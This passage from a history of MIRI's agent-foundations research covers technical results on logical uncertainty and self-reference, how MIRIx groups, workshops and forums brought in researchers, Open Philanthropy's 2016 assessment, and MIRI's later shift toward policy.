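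Suppose the agent could prove that crossing leads to an explosion. It would then have nothing to gain by crossing, so only the chicken rule could make it cross, and the troll would then blow up the bridge. The claim is therefore true if it is provable. By Löb's theorem, a system that can prove that a claim is true if provable can prove the claim itself. The agent therefore becomes certain that the bridge would explode and refuses to cross, even if the explosion would lower its score by only a millionth of a point. An agent based on logical induction may cross safely for a long time, then find this argument and stop.

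*Counterfactual Induction* later built proof length into a variant of logical induction to give definite answers about impossible worlds.

### Other posts from the events

MIRI says that two more forum posts discuss projects begun at workshops in 2015, though this leaves open how much of the work participants did there. *Fixed point theorem in the finite and infinite case* came from the decision theory workshop of 12–14 June. Theorems of this kind help researchers work out what an agent will do when its behaviour depends on proofs about its own behaviour. *What's logical coherence for anyway?* came from the logical uncertainty workshop of 7–9 August.

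The Summer Fellows Program's strongest case from the forum's own years is still inductive coherence, which Garrabrant defined there in 2015. The program's most visible batch of posts went to the forum's successor, the AI Alignment Forum. According to *AI Alignment Writing Day 2018*, everyone at that year's program had all of 10 July to write posts about ideas they had been considering. They produced 28, on subjects from logical uncertainty to a universal score for optimisers. The event produced the posts, but many of the ideas may have been older.

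### Kosoy's optimal predictors

Vanessa Kosoy was a contact for the MIRIx group in Tel Aviv and one of MIRI's paid research associates. Kosoy studied how well a program can estimate the answer to a question it doesn't have time to work out.

A predictor is given a yes-or-no question drawn at random from a large collection, and it answers with a number between 0 and 1. The true answer counts as 1 for yes and 0 for no, and the predictor's error is the square of the difference between its number and the true answer. A predictor is optimal if it runs in a feasible amount of time and no other feasible predictor has a noticeably smaller average error, meaning that any advantage another predictor has must shrink towards zero as the questions get harder.

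The Benford test, in which about 30.1% of the sentences are true, shows why this is a sensible standard. A predictor that always answers 0.5 has an average squared error of 0.25. One that always answers 0.301 has an error of about 0.21, the lowest of any constant answer. Since a program that always answers 0.301 is very fast, a predictor that keeps answering 0.5 cannot be optimal. Squaring the error matters because if the error were the absolute difference, the best constant answer would be 0.

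In August 2015, Kosoy proved on the forum that predictors of this kind pass a version of the Benford test. In this version, he judged algorithms by their average error on random questions, whereas Garrabrant had judged them on particular sequences of sentences.

Bourgon described the framework, by then called "optimal estimators", as a large separate body of work on logical uncertainty that might also be useful in decision theory. In 2016 it had not yet been formally published, though much of it was on the forum. It appeared as a journal paper in 2020, about five years after the Benford result.

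Nothing ties this work to the meetings in Tel Aviv. A MIRI workshop is a likelier influence, since Kosoy attended the one on logical uncertainty on 29–31 May 2015, less than three months before the Benford result, but attendance alone doesn't show that the workshop influenced the work. The forum's contribution is clearer. It gave a researcher outside Berkeley somewhere to publish a long series of technical results before there was a paper.

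### Benson-Tilsen's self-reflective distribution

Benson-Tilsen's post is about whether a system of probabilities can be right about its own probabilities. Simple versions lead to a paradox. Let L be the sentence "the system assigns L a probability below 0.5". If the system assigns L a probability of 0.3 and assigns probability 1 to that fact, it must also assign L a probability of 1, which contradicts the 0.3.

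Paul Christiano and colleagues had found a way round the paradox. If the system's probability for a sentence S lies strictly between two numbers a and b, the system must be certain that it does:

if a < P(S) < b, then P("a < P(S) < b") = 1

The system can know its own probabilities to any precision, but never exactly. It can then assign L a probability of exactly 0.5 without ever being certain whether that probability is above or below 0.5.

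Christiano had proved that such a system exists, but his proof used an extra symbol for the probabilities and did not define them. He asked whether a formula could define a system that was also right about that same formula. Benson-Tilsen (2015) showed in *A limit-computable, self-reflective distribution* that one can, and credited the results to Eisenstat as well.

The danger is that the underlying axioms might prove something about the formula's output that conflicts with what the system has to believe. The construction prevents this with a trick much like the chicken rule:

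1. It searches for a proof that its own probabilities cannot behave in some particular way.
2. If it finds one, it behaves in exactly that way. Consistent axioms therefore cannot contain such a proof.
3. If there is no such proof, it gives probabilities that satisfy Christiano's condition. A fixed-point theorem guarantees that they exist.

"Limit-computable" means that a program can approach the right answer by making guesses and revising them, but may never be able to tell when it has finished. The post also shows that no ordinary program can compute these probabilities to any desired precision, because such a program could be used to separate all the provable sentences from all the refutable ones, which is known to be impossible.

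Benson-Tilsen noted that leaving the system's behaviour out of its own axioms weakens the main reason for wanting such a system in an agent, since the agent cannot prove much of interest about its own beliefs. A commenter on the forum was less concerned, arguing that an agent could learn about its beliefs by observing them, provided that it was not already certain of something false. The commenter called the result more technical than illuminating but probably a necessary step. A harder problem was that a system that meets Christiano's condition cannot be certain that it does.

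Bourgon credited the post with helping MIRI understand which kinds of self-reference are possible. Neither he nor Benson-Tilsen attributed it to an event. The evidence shows only that both discoverers had ties to MIRI and that Eisenstat had been in the Waterloo reading group. The work continued on the forum, where a December 2015 post discussed a weaker condition, on expected values instead of probabilities, that a system can both satisfy and know it satisfies.

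## Did the forum bring new people into agent-foundations work?

The forum and the meetings helped a handful of people start long careers in agent foundations, and gave more people a place to publish a result or two. It is hard to tell how many of them would have done this work anyway. MIRI chose most of the people it invited, knew several of them already, and never published a count of those who came to a meeting but did no more work in the field.

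### What MIRI counted

Soares became MIRI's executive director in June 2015 and took questions on the EA Forum that month. When asked how MIRI measured its success, Soares listed, among other things, the number of forum posts, workshop attendees, research associates, and people outside MIRI's staff who had produced a technical result.

The figures below come from MIRI's reviews of 2014, 2016 and 2017 and Malo Bourgon's review of 2015, except for the number of fellows in 2016, which comes from MIRI's recap of that summer.

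| | 2014 | 2015 | 2016 | 2017 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MIRIx | 14 active groups; about 85 people had attended by March 2015 | 36 events | "dozens" of events | no figure |
| Research workshops | 1 | 6 in the summer | 6, of which 3 on agent foundations | 3, on agent foundations, machine learning and Paul Christiano's research |
| Summer fellows | no program yet | program held, no figure | 14 | program held, no figure |
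| Forum posts by MIRI researchers and collaborators | no figure | 139 | no figure | no figure |
| New research staff | 2 | 4 | 1 assistant | at least 5 |

The 139 posts are a poor measure of recruitment because Bourgon did not separate staff from outsiders. His list of the year's results is more useful. In it, he credits at least a dozen people outside the full-time staff with work on agent foundations. Five of them were Garrabrant's co-authors on the Benford paper, and several, including Demski and Kosoy, were paid research associates. These contributors were a real gain for a field in which MIRI had three full-time researchers at the start of the year.

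The meetings produced fewer hires than MIRI expected. In July 2015, MIRI's *An Astounding Year* described the summer events as a way to "loosen our talent bottleneck" and predicted a few hires from them. According to Bourgon, the events led directly to two job offers, to Garrabrant and Mihály Bárász. MIRI later said the 2015 fellows program had yielded one full-time and two part-time researchers.

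The program's one full-time recruit was almost certainly Garrabrant, since MIRI's other three new research fellows that year had started work or signed on by the program's first week. Garrabrant was already a MIRI contractor by then, so he was not new to MIRI.

The six summer workshops had between 30 and 42 places for people other than the four MIRI regulars, and the organisers had wanted at least 14 fellows. Two offers from roughly 50 places is a low rate, even allowing for people who took more than one place. MIRI's standards were part of the reason. In its review of 2017, MIRI said that it used to require an "extremely close fit" in research taste, and that the programming-heavy projects it had since begun were much easier to hire for.

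### Five people who came through

Abram Demski was a visiting researcher at MIRI in 2014 and a paid associate in 2015, and he joined its staff in 2017. He and Garrabrant then wrote *Embedded Agency*, an introduction to MIRI's research problems that the Alignment Forum recommended to beginners. The Los Angeles group gave Demski a project and a collaborator, and it probably helped him get the job, but he was working in the field before the group existed.

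Tsvi Benson-Tilsen also visited MIRI in 2014, before outsiders could use the forum, so the forum is very unlikely to have introduced him to agent foundations. He became a research associate in 2015, kept an index of the forum's decision-theory posts, and joined the staff in 2017.

Sam Eisenstat's career is the best evidence that the meetings and the forum together brought new people into agent-foundations work. In 2015 Eisenstat went from the Waterloo reading group to a MIRI workshop, then posted a refutation of the workshop's conjecture on the forum. MIRI hired Eisenstat in 2017. But Eisenstat was not a beginner and had already been teaching the others in Waterloo.

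Vanessa Kosoy kept producing results as a research associate but did not appear among the new staff in any of these reviews. One result, from 2017, applied methods from logical induction to ordinary sequence prediction, with no logic involved. Soares's measure was designed to capture productive outsiders like Kosoy, who did not need a post in Berkeley to contribute.

Bárász's case shows why job offers are an unreliable count of hires. Bourgon wrote in 2016 that Bárász planned to join, and in October of that year MIRI still described Bárász as signed on. MIRI then left Bárász out when it named its research hires for 2017, but that list was incomplete, so Bárász may still have joined.

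In June 2015, Soares had named another of the 2017 hires, Jesse Liptrap, as one of the individuals whose donations MIRI most valued. Liptrap may also have gone to meetings, but a person could evidently become known to MIRI without writing theorems on its forum.

### The problem of selection

These careers do not show that the meetings made anyone a better researcher. For the 2015 workshops, MIRI invited many of the most promising applicants and the people doing well in MIRIx groups. If MIRI judged them correctly, they would have done better work than most people even if the workshops had taught them nothing.

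A fair test would compare the people MIRI invited with applicants it only just turned down. MIRI published no such comparison, and it didn't say how many of the 85 or so early MIRIx participants ever wrote a forum post. MIRIx would look like one of the better recruitment schemes in AI safety if thirty of them had, but not if only three had.

Selection weakens the case for the workshops as teaching more than it weakens the case for MIRIx. MIRI funded the groups largely to find people, and finding an able mathematician and paying for a year of research is useful even if the scheme taught that person nothing. The case for MIRIx is weaker if MIRI would have found the same people anyway. It probably would have found Demski and Benson-Tilsen, since both visited MIRI in the year MIRIx began, but this is much less clear for Eisenstat.

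### Open Philanthropy's assessment

Open Philanthropy reviewed five of MIRI's recent results in 2016 before deciding how much to give. It asked MIRI to favour work by newer staff when choosing the results, because it wanted to know whether funding one more researcher would be worthwhile. Three of the five results were largely Garrabrant's and a fourth was Kosoy's, so the review partly assessed the people MIRI had just brought in.

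Open Philanthropy's advisers and the academics it consulted thought most of the work was technically nontrivial but nothing special. The exception was a paper by Fallenstein and Ramana Kumar on self-reference in a theorem prover. The advisers judged the total to be about what an intelligent, unsupervised graduate student might produce in one to three years. Kosoy's draft got very mixed reviews. Logical induction had not been written up, so only two people reviewed it, neither of them an outside academic.

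The advisers also doubted that the problems mattered much. They agreed strongly that the research was especially unlikely to help if deep learning led to transformative AI within 20 years.

MIRI had predicted that reviewers would be unimpressed unless they had time for much more discussion. The prediction came true, but MIRI had expected this whether or not it had made substantial progress, so the result isn't evidence either way.

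Soares gave a better reply in an EA Forum exchange, collected in *All of So8res's Comments + Replies*. He said that Open Philanthropy had asked for MIRI's most important results of 2015, and that the first on MIRI's list was that two approaches to logical uncertainty were incompatible. Someone who reviewed the paper on each approach separately could easily have missed this. A critic answered that MIRI should have sent whatever was best by academic standards. That would have been better tactics, but Soares was right that the incompatibility was important, because Garrabrant's attempt to get around it led to logical induction.

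Open Philanthropy gave MIRI $500,000. It had considered giving $1.5 million a year for two years, which would have let MIRI hire four to six more full-time researchers. Its doubts about MIRI's research therefore reduced the number of jobs for newcomers. The effect may not have lasted long, since Open Philanthropy gave MIRI $1.25 million in 2017.

Open Philanthropy was more favourable about the supply of researchers. It expected that supporting MIRI would increase the number of technical people who think carefully about AI safety, mostly without drawing them from places where they might do more good, such as the top AI labs. But it believed that MIRI's way of talking about the problem had often made mainstream AI researchers dismissive, or afraid to work on safety in case people associated them with MIRI. It did not quantify either effect or assess the forum or the MIRIx groups separately.

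### Replacing the forum

The people who ran the forum came to think it was bad at bringing in newcomers. In July 2018, *Announcing AlignmentForum.org Beta* said that parts of the old site's design had made it "harder to onboard new researchers" and somewhat difficult to maintain. It did not specify which parts, but an obvious candidate is the rule that hid a newcomer's link until two members had liked it.

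The forum's reputation was also a problem. In a discussion called *Meta: IAFF vs LessWrong*, one person who wrote about alignment on LessWrong admitted they had never posted or even linked anything on the forum because they assumed it was for "pages of equations". The rules had allowed semi-formal work since 2015, so this writer might have been welcome. The contributor who began the discussion was worried that many or even most researchers seemed to have moved to LessWrong, just when this contributor had hoped the forum would attract people from beyond MIRI's circle.

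The new site, the AI Alignment Forum, gave up the old one's separation from LessWrong. Habryka (2018), in *Announcing the new AI Alignment Forum*, explained how it worked:

1. Everything on the Alignment Forum also appears on LessWrong, where anybody can comment.
2. A member of the Alignment Forum can promote any LessWrong post or comment to it.
3. If members often promote a person's work and vote for it, the site recommends that person to the moderators as a possible member.

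A graduate student with a new proof could now publish it on LessWrong and answer questions about it there the same day. The proof would have readers even if no forum member noticed it.

Becoming a member was also hard. One LessWrong user disliked the "explicit status stratification" of special marks and votes for approved people, and another later complained that LessWrong users who wanted to join could mostly just wait and hope. Three years after the launch, the forum had between 50 and 100 members, and working on alignment professionally was not enough to qualify. In August 2021 the administrators began letting non-members submit work for review directly.

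### The writing days

The beta version of the AI Alignment Forum opened on 10 July 2018, the same day that year's summer fellows wrote their 28 posts. That was a fifth as many as MIRI's researchers and collaborators had posted on the old Intelligent Agent Foundations Forum in all of 2015. According to a comment on the beta announcement, the previous year's program had produced about two posts.

The new site's rules probably had little to do with this increase. The fellows had the day free to write, and someone had visited to discuss what they might write and why it was worth doing. Garrabrant had picked up the habit of posting in much the same way at the May 2015 workshop. For people who already have ideas, free time and encouragement may matter more than the details of an admission system.

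Because the posts were all published at once, readers complained that they could not digest so many, and fellows commented on one another's work less than the organisers had hoped.

The program held another such day in August 2019, its fifth year. Pace (2019), in *AI Alignment Writing Day Roundup #1*, counted 34 posts made in less than 24 hours and republished some of them a week later so that people could read them properly. Pace's *AI Alignment Writing Day 2019* lists 33 posts, six of them by MIRI's staff or Pace himself. The other 27 were by 20 people, and 21 of those posts received at least one comment.

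Some of them continued the old forum's research. John Wentworth set out to show that a market of traders can represent any possible logical inductor. Donald Hobson began a series on logical counterfactuals that used something similar to proof length, an idea Eisenstat had seriously undermined four years earlier. Others were far from agent foundations, such as Daniel Kokotajlo's post arguing that one project could gain a decisive advantage even if AI progressed gradually. MIRI's *September 2019 Newsletter* (2019) highlighted both kinds. The day got people writing about alignment in general, and some of that writing was on agent foundations.

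The local groups and the fellows program also had people in common. Alex Mennen and Vladimir Mikulik wrote posts at the 2018 writing day, and MIRI's last list of MIRIx contacts includes Mennen for Los Angeles and Mikulik for Oxford. It is unclear whether they ran the groups before or after they were fellows.

### MIRI turns to policy

From early 2017 MIRI increasingly kept its research results private, which left newcomers with less current work to read and respond to. In *Leaving MIRI, Seeking Funding*, Demski (2024) described feeling somewhat burned out on secret research. He thought the lack of the feedback that public work gets slowed it down significantly, though some people at MIRI disagreed.

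MIRI then stopped treating technical research as its main hope. In *MIRI 2024 Mission and Strategy Update*, Bourgon (2024) wrote that alignment researchers were very unlikely to make progress fast enough to prevent human extinction. In 2023, MIRI had therefore begun working for an international agreement to halt progress towards smarter-than-human AI. In its *April 2024 Newsletter* (2024), MIRI called public communication and policy change its new top priority, and said it would keep supporting some technical research.

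Agent foundations was part of that only briefly. At the end of June 2024 the agent-foundations team, including Garrabrant, left to work independently. MIRI (2024) explained that Soares and Yudkowsky, who had sponsored the team, had grown pessimistic about getting significant results in the time available. MIRI had considered giving the team a new focus, or keeping it as a separate group with its own funding. The reasoning partly resembles Open Philanthropy's doubts in 2016, which were also strongest for scenarios where powerful AI came soon.

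Demski had been out of a job for a little over a month when he wrote his post. He planned to continue working on agent foundations in public, writing on LessWrong and the Alignment Forum and letting anyone listen to some of his research calls. He asked readers to fund him through Patreon.

MIRIx had also ended by 2024. Its last list had 15 groups, one more than in early 2015. MIRI has since used a fellowship to look for staff again, but in a different field. *Announcing: MIRI Technical Governance Team Research Fellowship* (yams, peterbarnett and colleagues, 2025) describes a plan for eight weeks of research between February and August 2026, and lists finding full-time hires for MIRI's governance team as one of the main goals.
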